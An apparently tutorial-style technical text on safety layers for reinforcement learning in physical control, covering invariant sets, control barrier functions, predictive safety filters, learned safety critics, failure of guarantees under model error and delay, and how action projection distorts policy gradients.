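Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s each second, so it needs 2 m to stop and will hit the wall even if it brakes fully. A safety layer that checks only that the robot's predicted position at the next step is not past the wall will miss this. If the robot acts every 0.1 seconds and the policy proposes to keep going at the same speed, the predicted distance is 0.8 m, so the layer allows the action. It does the same at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 m. By then the robot is touching the wall at 2 m/s, and the brakes are too weak to keep it from going past the limit at the next step. Braking fully from the start would have cut the impact speed to 1.4 m/s.

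Cooling plants have the same problem when equipment responds slowly. Suppose a hall must stay at or below 32 °C. It is now at 29.5 °C and warms by 1.5 °C every 15-minute step, and a standby chiller takes 30 minutes to deliver cold air. The hall will be at 31 °C after one step, so a one-step check allows an action that leaves the chiller off. But the hall will reach 32.5 °C after two steps even if the chiller starts now.

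### Keeping a safe action available

The layer needs *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a safe action exists now and the layer applies it, a safe action must also exist at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues build this into their definition of a verified action, which must lead to a state that is within the limits and has at least one verified action of its own. By induction, a system that starts in a state with a verified action can stay within its limits until the end of the episode.

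The induction is easy, but the definition of a safe action refers to itself. To verify one action, the safety layer would have to verify another in the next state, and so on without end. Engineers can avoid these endless checks by working out a set of permanently safe states in advance, describing such a set by a formula, computing a backup plan at every step, or training a network to estimate how close the system is to failure.

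### Invariant sets

The robot can stop in time if its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$ towards it satisfy

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $b$ is the strongest possible deceleration, here 1 m/s². These states form an *invariant set*, a set of states from which some permitted action always keeps the system inside the set. Here that action is full braking, which shortens the stopping distance by exactly as much as the robot travels.

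With such a set, the safety layer can go back to checking a single step. It approves an action only if the next state lies in the invariant set, and a robot that obeys this rule from the start never gets to 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s. In their benchmarks, Krasowski and colleagues computed the set beforehand, and during operation they only checked that every state that could follow an action lay inside it.

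Several states can follow one action because no machine behaves exactly as its model predicts. Each state in a *robust* control invariant set must therefore have an action that keeps the system inside the set for every disturbance up to a stated size. Building such a set requires a model of the machine and a bound on everything the model leaves out. If the system starts inside the set and the bound holds, it respects its limits at every step, during and after training. Krasowski and colleagues call a model *conformant* if its predictions cover all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and they regard provably safe methods as inapplicable where no such model is available. A conformant model can be much simpler than the machine, as long as it errs on the side of predicting too many outcomes.

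They also note that engineers often weaken the specification itself. A self-driving car can't always prevent another driver from hitting it, so designers may leave unavoidable collisions caused by others out of the specification.

The main obstacle is computing the safe set. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does this by working backwards in time, but Jun and Joa (2026) note in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* that it scales poorly with the number of state variables. The braking robot has two, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points. A drone with 12 state variables would need $10^{24}$. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) put the practical limit for such computations at three or four state variables.

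Larger systems have to use simpler, smaller invariant sets, which reduces performance. For speeds up to 2 m/s, the rule $d \ge 2v$ (stay at least two seconds' travel from the wall) also defines an invariant set, and its straight edge makes it easy to compute with. But it requires 4 m at 2 m/s, twice the real stopping distance, and 2 m at 1 m/s, four times the real one. The rule therefore keeps the policy out of some states from which the robot could still stop in time.

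### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* describes an invariant set by a formula. It assigns each state a number $h(s)$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The layer then accepts only actions for which

$$h(s') \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

The designer chooses $\gamma$, which is not the discount factor. If $h$ starts at a positive value $h_0$, it is at least $(1-\gamma)^k h_0$ after $k$ steps, so it never becomes negative. Outside the set, the same condition requires the violation to shrink by at least a fraction $\gamma$ at each step.

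For the braking robot, the natural choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h = d - v^2/2$. If the robot accelerates towards the wall at $a$ for 0.1 seconds, the equations of motion give

$$h(s') = h(s) - (1+a)(0.1\,v + 0.005\,a)$$

Full braking, $a=-1$, leaves $h$ unchanged. The barrier condition becomes $(1+a)(0.1v+0.005a) \le \gamma h$, which limits the acceleration more tightly as the wall comes closer. The table shows the highest permitted acceleration at 2 m/s, for a motor that can deliver anything between −1 and 1 m/s²:

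| Distance to wall | $h$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 | 1 | −0.49 |
| 2.2 m | 0.2 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 m | −1 | none | none |

Unlike the check on position, the barrier condition has no solution at 1 m, so the layer would raise the alarm there immediately. With $\gamma = 1$, the layer only requires the next state to be in the set, and the robot may accelerate until shortly before it has to brake with full force. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it brakes earlier and more gently, which leaves some room for error, but it can't speed up even at 4 m, twice its stopping distance.

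The projection takes little compute during operation. In continuous time, the condition is linear in the action for a large class of machines, so the projection is the same kind of quadratic program as with the one-step linear model. Finding $h$ is the hard part, and an obvious choice may not work. Suppose a designer uses the distance to the wall, $h = d$, with $\gamma = 0.1$. At 2 m from the wall, the condition still lets the robot hold its speed of 2 m/s. One step later, at 1.8 m, the condition requires a deceleration of 4 m/s², four times what the brakes can deliver.

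A barrier function protects the system only if the actuators can always satisfy its condition. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives a test for regions in which a barrier filter with actuator limits always has a solution. For nonlinear machines, it isn't easy to find a barrier function with a large safe set, according to *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025). The usual solution is to start with a barrier function that has a small safe set and a known backup controller, then enlarge the set by predicting ahead.

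### Predictive safety filters

Instead of describing all safe states in advance, a *predictive safety filter* checks the current one by looking for a way out. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed such a filter for reinforcement learning. At every step it computes a plan of $N$ actions:

$$\min_{\tilde a_0,\dots,\tilde a_{N-1}} \lVert \tilde a_0 - a\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,\tilde a_i),\quad s_i \in \mathcal{S},\quad \tilde a_i\in\mathcal{A},\quad s_N\in\mathcal{S}_f$$

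The function $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states within the limits, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions that the actuators can deliver. $\mathcal{S}_f$ is the *terminal safe set*, a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The plan starts at the current state, and only its first action has to resemble the policy's proposal $a$. The remaining actions show that the system could still reach $\mathcal{S}_f$ after the first one. The machine carries out the first action, and the filter plans again.

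If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set in one fewer step, so the filter searches again with a horizon of $N-1$. It can keep shortening the horizon until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. In their 2021 formulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger require the terminal set to be invariant. The filter can then extend the old plan by one more safe action, so a plan of full length always exists.

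For the braking robot, the terminal set could be all states in which it stands still in front of the wall. At 3 m and 2 m/s, a filter with a three-second horizon would allow full acceleration, because the robot could still stop in time afterwards. The barrier condition with $\gamma = 0.1$ would require braking at half strength. With a short horizon, however, the predictive filter is more cautious than the barrier condition. If the horizon is one second, every plan has to end in a standstill within one second, so the robot could never exceed 1 m/s, even 100 m from the wall. Avoiding this requires a longer horizon, which takes more computation, or a larger terminal set, which brings back the problem of finding invariant sets.

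Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for a model learned from data. The predicted path then has an error that can grow with every step, so the filter tightens the limits along the plan. At step $i$ it reduces each limit by the fraction

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for one step. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can pull the system back to its planned path, with smaller values meaning faster. They prove that the system then respects its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability. The proof requires a terminal safe set, a feasible plan at the start and a feedback controller that could follow the plans, although the filter never has to compute this controller. The model error must also stay below a bound, at all times together, with the chosen probability. The theorem says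 that a sufficiently small bound exists for every tightening but not how small it is, so they suggest finding it by simulation.

Their example is a simulated pendulum that has to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The filter planned 20 steps ahead with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$. By the formula above, these values tighten the limits at the end of the plan by 38%, which shrinks the terminal set from 30° either side of the bottom position to about 19°. The policy learned the swing-up within eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the policy broke the limits. They tuned the tightening by random simulation, so the lack of violations is a test result that doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

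A filter that only enforces limits may let a car weave from side to side within its lane. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add conditions that also stabilize the system, and demonstrate them on a driver-assistance task in which the car follows a reference path.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) replace the model with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data. Where the networks disagree, there is too little data to trust the prediction. The filter requires every plan to stay in regions where the networks largely agree, respect the limits and end in a terminal set. It also places an ellipsoid around the predicted path, which grows at each step and should contain every state the system might reach. In simulations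 of a pole on a cart, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 runs. That test assumed that the largest disturbance and how sharply the system's behaviour can change were known, but they often aren't in practice.

The version they combined with reinforcement learning leaves out the allowance for linearisation error and the feedback along the plan. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantee. In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone, this version had fewer violations than an earlier neural-network filter and earned similar returns. They list slow computation as another main limitation and haven't yet tested the filter on hardware.

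Jun and Joa examine caution that comes from staying close to a policy's preferred route rather than from safety margins. Their simulated car can park in any of four places, and its policy proposes a route to each. In 50 test layouts, a wall blocks the side that the policy initially prefers. An ordinary predictive filter that stays close to the preferred route stopped safely at the wall every time and never reached a parking place. With a horizon of two seconds and the wall removed, the same filter succeeded in all 50 runs. Jun and Joa's own filter searches for a safe path that is likely under all four routes together, so it can switch to another route. It parked successfully in 99 of 100 runs with and without the wall, and had no collisions.

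The filter has no terminal set, which normally means that recursive feasibility is not guaranteed. The omission does little harm in this simulation because the car's speed matches the command within one 0.1-second step, so the car can stop within 0.3 m even at its top speed of 3 m/s. The absence of collisions is therefore weak evidence that the filter would keep a vehicle with realistic brakes safe.

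### Learned safety critics

A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates from experience whether the system will stay safe. It doesn't need the machine's equations, but it needs examples of failure, usually many, so it is mainly suitable for training in a simulator.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains a safety critic for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Such robots often fail with a delay, as when a foot catches on the ground and the robot falls several steps later. The critic therefore learns from recorded walks in which a state counts as safe if the robot did not fail within the next $H$ steps. Failures become rare as the policy improves, so the training program stores unsafe examples separately and draws 80% of each batch from them. The critic is an ensemble of five, and the safety layer uses an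 average of the most pessimistic estimates.

To turn this estimate into a correction, the paper requires the safety value $h$ to satisfy a barrier condition with a margin $c$:

$$h(s') - c \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,\big(h(s) - c\big)$$

The settings are $\eta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$. The layer approximates the left-hand side by a linear function of the action near the policy's proposal. That gives a single linear limit, so the closed-form projection applies, with the squared slack described earlier.

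The layer must predict how an action changes the next safety value, and the paper offers two ways to do this. The *state critic* rates the safety of a state, much as $V(s)$ does for rewards. The layer simulates the proposed action and rates the resulting state. The *state-action critic* corresponds to $Q(s,a)$ and predicts the next safety value directly from the current state and action, without a simulator. Any error in the simulator affects the state critic's prediction. In one run on uneven ground, it predicted that the safety value would drop to about 0.5 when it stayed close to 1, so the layer corrected actions that needed no correction. The state-action critic did better when the robot was pushed or walked on unfamiliar terrain, while the state critic did better when large random errors frequently disturbed the actions.

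The main experiments trained the robot on flat ground, using the state-action critic with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that keeps each change to the policy small. The tests, on flat and uneven ground, added strong random errors to the actions or pushed the robot twice as hard as in training. PPO alone failed quickly when the actions were noisy. A network-based barrier function that looks only one step ahead helped, but the state-action critic had the highest success rates overall.

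In a comparison of horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, looking further ahead helped only up to a point. A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) worked best. With 50 steps the critic became too cautious, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it's unclear which value produced the main results.

The paper also compares the critic's warnings with those of SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls of humanoid robots, while pushes disturb the robot:

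| | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Average warning time | 0.60 s | 0.24 s | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The new critic misses fewer failures and warns earlier, but gives more false alarms. It warns earlier partly because of the set-up, since SafeFall's training labels only the last 0.1 seconds before a fall as unsafe. The accuracy figures are inconsistent with the error rates in the first two rows, which imply an accuracy of at least 75% in every column. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

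The paper measures safety but doesn't prove that the robot stays upright, and even the best version sometimes fails. Training penalizes the critic for violating the barrier condition, but the network may still violate it in states that the training data don't cover. A "safe" label means only that the robot didn't fail within the horizon under the policy used at the time, not that it wouldn't fail later. Proving such properties for a trained network is generally difficult, and *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral for Safe Nonlinear Predictive Control* (2026) describes the formal verification of learned safety certificates as an open problem.

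### How the guarantees fail

Even a proven guarantee holds only as long as its assumptions do. The braking robot shows what three common errors cost if the designer allows for the worst case. Suppose its speedometer reads 2 m/s:

| What the designer allows for | Measured distance needed to stop |
| --- | --- |
| No errors | 2.00 m |
| Brakes that may deliver only 0.8 m/s² | 2.50 m |
| Readings that may be wrong by 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s | 2.31 m |
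| Brakes that respond 0.1 s late | 2.20 m |
| All of these together | 3.07 m |

The weak brakes are an example of *model error*. A layer that assumes the robot can brake at 1 m/s² would let it come within 2 m of the wall at full speed, and on a slippery floor the robot would then hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The usual remedy is a robust invariant set or a tightened plan, built for the weakest brakes the designer considers possible.

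*Sensor noise* can make an unsafe state look safe. If the error has a known maximum, the layer can use the worst state that fits the reading, which amounts to a fixed margin. Many noise models, such as the normal distribution, have no maximum error, so the designer has to choose a cutoff and accept a small probability of failure. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods instead of hard guarantees when measurement errors, model errors or disturbances have no known bound.

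*Delay* means that the state changes before the action takes effect. In the table, the robot travels another 0.2 m before the brakes grip. If the delay is known, the layer can use the commands it has already sent to predict where the robot will be when the new action takes effect, and correct the action for that state. The state then includes the commands that have not yet taken effect. If the delay varies, the margin must cover the longest delay. The Go2 study added random delays and sensor noise during training, which may make a policy more robust but does not establish a bound.

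All these margins reduce performance even when nothing goes wrong. If the designer allows for all three errors, the robot is limited to about 1.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s when it's 2 m from the wall.

A disturbance larger than the designer allowed for, such as someone pushing the robot towards the wall or a cooling unit breaking down, can leave the safe action set empty. The projection then has no solution. Slack variables let the calculation continue, but they have to cover the whole plan. With slack on the next step only, a layer would not correct the action of the robot at 1 m and 2 m/s until it touched the wall. Every plan breaks the limit in this case, so a predictive filter with slack would choose the one with the smallest total violation. That plan is to brake fully at once, and the robot would hit the wall with half the energy.

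Wabersich and Zeilinger developed this into a recovery method in 2021. Their filter first finds the least it must loosen the limits for a plan to exist. It then loosens them by that amount and finds the action closest to the policy's proposal. If a plan can meet the original limits, they stay unchanged. This slack ensures that the filter always finds an action, but not that the system returns to safety. They therefore tighten the limits slightly with each step of the plan and use a barrier function for the terminal set. With these additions, they prove that the system converges back to the safe set from a region around it, provided that no further unexpected disturbance occurs.

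The other common response is to use a fallback controller, like the conservative ones in industrial plants. The rest of the last valid plan can also serve as a fallback. Frauenknecht and colleagues use it together with slack when their filter finds no solution. But an old plan is only reliable while the system is close to its planned path, and a hard push can invalidate both the old plan and the new one.

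The recovery proof doesn't establish how large the violation will be or how long it will last. In a server hall, a few minutes slightly above the limit may do no damage, so eventually returning below it can be enough. For a robot next to a wall or a person, the harm occurs at first contact.

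## How does projection change what the policy learns?

In the server-hall example, the policy proposed supply air 2 °C warmer and 0.5 kg per second less airflow, or $a = (2, -0.5)$. The safety layer replaced this with $a_{\text{safe}} = (1.28, 0.04)$. The reward depends on how the hall responds to the corrected action, but training can only change the policy's weights, which produced the original proposal. Training therefore requires working out how a different proposal would have changed the result, and there are two ways to do this.

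### Two training arrangements

*Safe-environment training* treats the layer as part of the machine. The program records the proposal $(2, -0.5)$ with the reward and the next state. The critic learns values for proposals and has to learn the layer's effect from the data. Markgraf and colleagues note that this leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so any theoretical guarantees it had still apply.

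*Safe-policy training* treats the safety layer as the last step of the policy. The program records the corrected action, $(1.28, 0.04)$, so the critic learns values only for corrected actions. The program must also project the next action used in the critic's target. It updates the policy's weights by passing the critic's gradient backwards through the projection.

In the table, $\Phi(s,a)$ is the projection of the proposed action $a$ in state $s$. Its *Jacobian* $J_\Phi$ is a matrix of derivatives that shows how much each component of the corrected action changes when a component of the proposed action changes.

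| | Safe-environment training | Safe-policy training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action given to the critic | Proposal $a$ | Corrected action $a_{\text{safe}}$ |
| Critic's target | $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$ | $r + \gamma Q(s', \Phi(s',a'))$ |
| Gradient for a deterministic policy | $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$ | $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,J_\Phi\,\nabla_{a_{\text{safe}}} Q(s,a_{\text{safe}})$ |
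| What training optimises | The proposals, on a machine that includes the layer | Policy and layer together, on the original machine |

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. In each, the policy proposes an action based on the state, projection corrects it, and the corrected action determines the reward and the next state. A policy with given weights therefore earns the same expected return either way. No safe policy can earn more than the best policy in safe-environment training, because projection leaves safe actions unchanged, so the safe policy could propose the same actions there and earn just as much.

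The proof assumes that the safe action set is convex and never empty in the states the system visits. It does not show that training finds the best policy, which Markgraf and colleagues acknowledge rarely happens when states and actions are continuous.

The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that trains without the layer and receives it afterwards. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show the problem for *Q-learning*, a method that has no actor and picks the action with the best critic value. Suppose the return is highest at the proposed action, $(2, -0.5)$, and falls by $4x^2 + y^2$ when the supply air differs from that by $x$ °C and the airflow by $y$ kg per second. The projected action $(1.28, 0.04)$ then lowers the return by 2.37. The action $(1.65, 0.54)$ also keeps the hall at 27 °C and lowers the return by only 1.56, but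 projection doesn't select it because it is farther from the proposal. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the best critic value instead of projecting.

An actor that trains with the layer can learn to propose $(1.65, 0.54)$ directly. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained without the layer may even fail once the layer restricts it, because it never learned a safe alternative.

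### Differentiating a projection

Safe-policy training needs the Jacobian of the projection. With a single linear limit, the program can differentiate the closed-form correction directly. With several limits, a solver usually finds the corrected action by iteration, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues note in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019) that differentiating every step of the solver gives only an approximate derivative and requires separate work for each algorithm.

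The *implicit function theorem* avoids this. If a set of equations links an output to an input, the theorem gives the derivative of the output with respect to the input without an explicit formula for the output, as long as the equations are smooth and a certain matrix is invertible. For a quadratic program, these equations are the KKT conditions, which hold at the solution whatever method the solver used. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) used this idea to make a quadratic program a trainable layer in a neural network.

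Write the limits as $g_i^\top \tilde a \le h_i$, where $h_i = c_i^{\max} - c_i(s)$. The corrected action and its multipliers satisfy

$$a_{\text{safe}} - a + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_i\,(g_i^\top a_{\text{safe}} - h_i) = 0$$

If the proposal changes by a small amount $da$, the corrected action and the multipliers must change so that both equations still hold:

$$da_{\text{safe}} - da + \sum_i g_i\, d\lambda_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d\lambda_i\,(g_i^\top a_{\text{safe}} - h_i) + \lambda_i\, g_i^\top da_{\text{safe}} = 0$$

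For an inactive limit, $\lambda_i$ is zero and the bracket is not, so $d\lambda_i$ must be zero and the limit has no effect on $da_{\text{safe}}$. For an active limit, the bracket is zero and $\lambda_i$ is positive, so $g_i^\top da_{\text{safe}} = 0$, which means the corrected action can move along the boundary but not off it.

Suppose exactly one limit is active. Multiplying the left-hand equation by $g^\top$ gives $d\lambda = g^\top da/(g^\top g)$, and substituting this back gives

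$$da_{\text{safe}} = J_\Phi\,da, \qquad J_\Phi = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term removes the part of any change that points along $g$, at right angles to the boundary. With $g = (0.8, -0.6)$,

$$J_\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

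If the policy proposes another 0.1 °C of warming, the corrected action changes by $(0.036, 0.048)$. The layer allows about a third of the extra warming and adds airflow to make up for it.

Now suppose the reward favours a hall well below its limit. The critic's gradient at the corrected action might then be $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which calls for cooler air and more airflow. This direction points straight into the safe action set. But the Jacobian turns it into

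$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.288 + 0.288 \\ -0.384 + 0.384 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The policy receives no update from this state, although the critic's direction is right. The calculation is correct, because a gradient only measures the effect of tiny steps, and tiny steps here don't change the executed action. If the proposal moves 0.1 in the critic's direction, to $(1.92, -0.44)$, the layer still executes $(1.28, 0.04)$. The proposal would have to move 0.9 before the executed action changed.

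More active limits remove more of the gradient. If the matrix $G$ contains the $g_i$ of the active limits as its rows, and none is a combination of the others, the Jacobian is

$$J_\Phi = I - G^\top (G G^\top)^{-1} G$$

Each independent active limit removes one dimension from the gradient, so two such limits remove all of a two-dimensional gradient. This happens in the cooling example when the fans already run at full speed and the corrected action is $(1.25, 0)$, where the temperature and fan limits meet. No small change to the proposal moves the corrected action from that corner, so the gradient is zero. A controller with one setpoint loses its whole gradient as soon as the layer clips the setpoint. A seven-joint arm with one active limit keeps six of its seven dimensions.

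Gros and colleagues also derive the projection's Jacobian for curved limits, where it weakens the part of the gradient along the boundary as well. If the safe action set is a disc and the proposed action lies two radii from its center, the projection halves that part of the gradient.

They warn against training the critic on corrected actions but leaving the Jacobian out of the policy's gradient, which generally biases the update. In the example where the return peaks at $(2, -0.5)$, the critic's gradient at $(1.28, 0.04)$ is $(5.76, -1.08)$. Multiplying by the Jacobian gives $(1.56, 2.07)$, which points along the boundary towards the best safe action. Without the Jacobian, the update also pushes the proposal farther outside the set. This doesn't change what the hall receives in this state, but it may do harm in other states, because the same weights produce the proposals there. But leaving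 out the Jacobian would also let the inward gradient $(-0.8, 0.6)$ through, and in that case the biased update could be more useful than the unbiased one, which is zero.

### What the software does

During training, Amos and Kolter compute only the Jacobian's product with the gradient coming back from the critic, not the whole Jacobian. This takes one linear system, and their solver has already factorised nearly the same matrix to find the corrected action, so the backward step adds almost no computation. They also solve many quadratic programs at once on a graphics processor. A batch of 128 random problems, each with 100 variables and 100 limits, took 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for a commercial solver that handled them one at a time. But the computation needed for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of variables or limits, and they put the practical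 maximum at about 1,000 variables, or far fewer for use in real time.

Using their layer requires rewriting the problem in a fixed standard form. Agrawal and colleagues automated this step with a library called cvxpylayers. The user writes a convex problem in ordinary mathematical notation, and the library converts it to standard form, solves it and differentiates the solution. Markgraf and colleagues used this library to train their safe policies.

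The derivative doesn't exist at some proposals, such as $(1.28, 0.04)$, where a small step inwards changes the executed action by the full amount but a small step outwards changes nothing. Amos and Kolter prove that such points make up a vanishingly small share of all inputs. When the linear system has no unique solution there, cvxpylayers uses a least-squares solution. This keeps training from crashing, but a proposal outside the set still gets no inward gradient, because the exact derivative in that direction is zero.

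### Action aliasing

Markgraf and colleagues use the term *action aliasing* for the underlying problem, which is that many different unsafe actions lead to the same safe one. The *normal cone* describes which actions these are. For a point $b$ on the boundary of a convex safe action set, it contains every direction that points away from the whole set:

$$N(b) = \{\, n \;:\; n^\top(\tilde a - b) \le 0 \ \text{ for every safe action } \tilde a \,\}$$

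The layer projects every proposal $b + n$ to $b$ when $n$ is in the normal cone at $b$. This follows from the KKT conditions, which give $a = a_{\text{safe}} + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ for a proposal $a$. For linear limits, the active $g_i$ span the cone.

On a flat stretch of boundary, the cone is a single ray. The proposals $(2, -0.5)$ and $(2.88, -1.16)$ both lie on the ray that starts at $(1.28, 0.04)$ in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, so both are projected to $(1.28, 0.04)$ and the hall gets the same air. At a corner, the cone is a wedge. With the limits $a_1 \le 1$ and $a_2 \le 1$, every proposal with both components above 1 becomes $(1, 1)$.

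In safe-environment training, aliasing flattens the critic. Two aliased proposals lead to the same distribution of rewards and next states, so their true values are equal:

$$Q(s,\, b + n) = Q(s,\, b) \quad\text{for every } n \in N(b)$$

A critic that has learned these values perfectly has no slope along the ray, so the actor gets no gradient to move its proposal back towards the safe action set. In safe-policy training, the critic can have the correct slope at $b$, but the projection's Jacobian removes it because the Jacobian is *rank-deficient*, meaning that it maps some directions to zero. Walter and colleagues prove that the Jacobian is rank-deficient at every unsafe action where the projection is differentiable, for a common family of flat-sided safe sets and under a standard regularity condition. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) calls the resulting loss of gradient the "zero-gradient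 issue".

With perfect critics, the two effects are the same. The value of a proposal is the value of its projection, so for a given policy

$$Q_{\text{env}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{pol}}(s,\Phi(s,a)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_a Q_{\text{env}} = J_\Phi\,\nabla_{a_{\text{safe}}} Q_{\text{pol}}$$

where the subscripts mark the critics of the two arrangements. (The general chain rule has a transpose here, but the Jacobian of this projection is symmetric.) Both arrangements would then update a deterministic policy in the same way. In practice they differ because critics have errors.

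### Why an imperfect critic can help

Suppose a controller sets only the supply air temperature, which may be at most 22 °C. The best setpoint is 20 °C, and the return falls with the square of the distance from it. In safe-environment training, the true value of a proposal $a$ is $-(a-20)^2$ up to 22 °C and stays at −4 above that, because projection lowers every warmer proposal to 22 °C. The value curve therefore bends sharply at 22 °C.

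A neural network will often round off such a bend. Averaging the values over 1 °C on either side of each point roughly imitates this. At a proposal of 22.5 °C, the averaged curve has a slope of −0.875. This slope is an error in the critic, but it helps because the actor lowers its proposal and soon reaches the safe range. At 25 °C, though, the averaged curve is still flat. A poorly fitted critic can just as easily slope upwards outside the safe range and drive the proposal farther out.

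In safe-policy training, the critic's slope at 22 °C is −4, which is correct and steep. But the program multiplies it by the derivative of the clipping, which is zero, so the product is zero however accurate the critic is. Only updates from other states can move the proposal in this state, because they change the same weights, but they don't necessarily move it in the right direction. Markgraf and colleagues therefore conclude that, when the policy is deterministic, aliasing does more harm in safe-policy training, and their experiments with TD3 broadly support this.

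An experiment with a simulated drone illustrates both effects in a single state. Critics were trained on random actions in that state, and one action was then adjusted for 50 steps to raise its predicted return. Without a safety layer, the action reached the best safe action. In safe-environment training, it settled outside the safe set, and projecting it back didn't give the best safe action. In safe-policy training, the action didn't improve in the direction perpendicular to the safe set's boundary, so it also missed the best safe action.

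The harm from losing the perpendicular part of the gradient depends on where the best safe action lies. If it lies on a flat stretch of the boundary, the loss does little harm, because the executed action only has to move along the boundary. This may be true of a cooling plant whose cheapest operating point is right at the temperature limit. If the reward is highest in a cooler hall, the best action lies inside the safe set, and the policy needs the perpendicular part to reach it.

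Training can get stuck at a corner even when the best action is on the boundary. With the limits $a_1 \le 1$ and $a_2 \le 1$, suppose the best action is $(1, 0)$ and the policy proposes $(2, 3)$. The layer projects this proposal to $(1, 1)$. The corrected action should then move along the edge toward $(1, 0)$, but the projection's Jacobian is zero at the proposal, so the proposal doesn't change. Markgraf and colleagues saw safe-policy training get stuck at a corner in their second illustration, where a robot steers around obstacles.

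### Random proposals pile up on the boundary

In the one-setpoint example, suppose a stochastic policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 23 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. About 84% of the proposals exceed 22 °C, and the layer lowers each of them to 22 °C, so the executed setpoint has about an 84% chance of being exactly 22 °C. With two setpoints, probability concentrates along the edges and at the corners of the safe action set.

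Projection causes a problem for methods like A2C, whose gradient contains $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the gradient of the policy's log probability density with respect to its parameters. Executed actions have no ordinary density on the boundary of the safe set, because projection puts a positive probability on a single point or line. The projection also usually has no simple formula that could be used to calculate a substitute.

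Gros and colleagues prove that the program can avoid this distribution altogether:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A(s, a_{\text{safe}})\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The policy gradient estimate combines the advantage of the executed action with the probability of the action the policy sampled before projection. If the advantages are correct, this estimate equals, on average, the true gradient of the return with the safety layer in place.

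The proof starts with a softened projection, which adds a small penalty that grows without limit near the boundary of the safe action set. This keeps every output strictly inside the set, and at least locally, each output comes from a single proposal. The density of the executed action is therefore the density of the proposal times a factor for how much the projection stretches or squeezes the space around the proposal. This factor depends on the safety layer but not on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient of the log density with respect to those weights. Shrinking the penalty to zero gives the result for the ordinary projection. The same estimate works with a predictive safety filter, as long as the filter's objective for the rest of the plan doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

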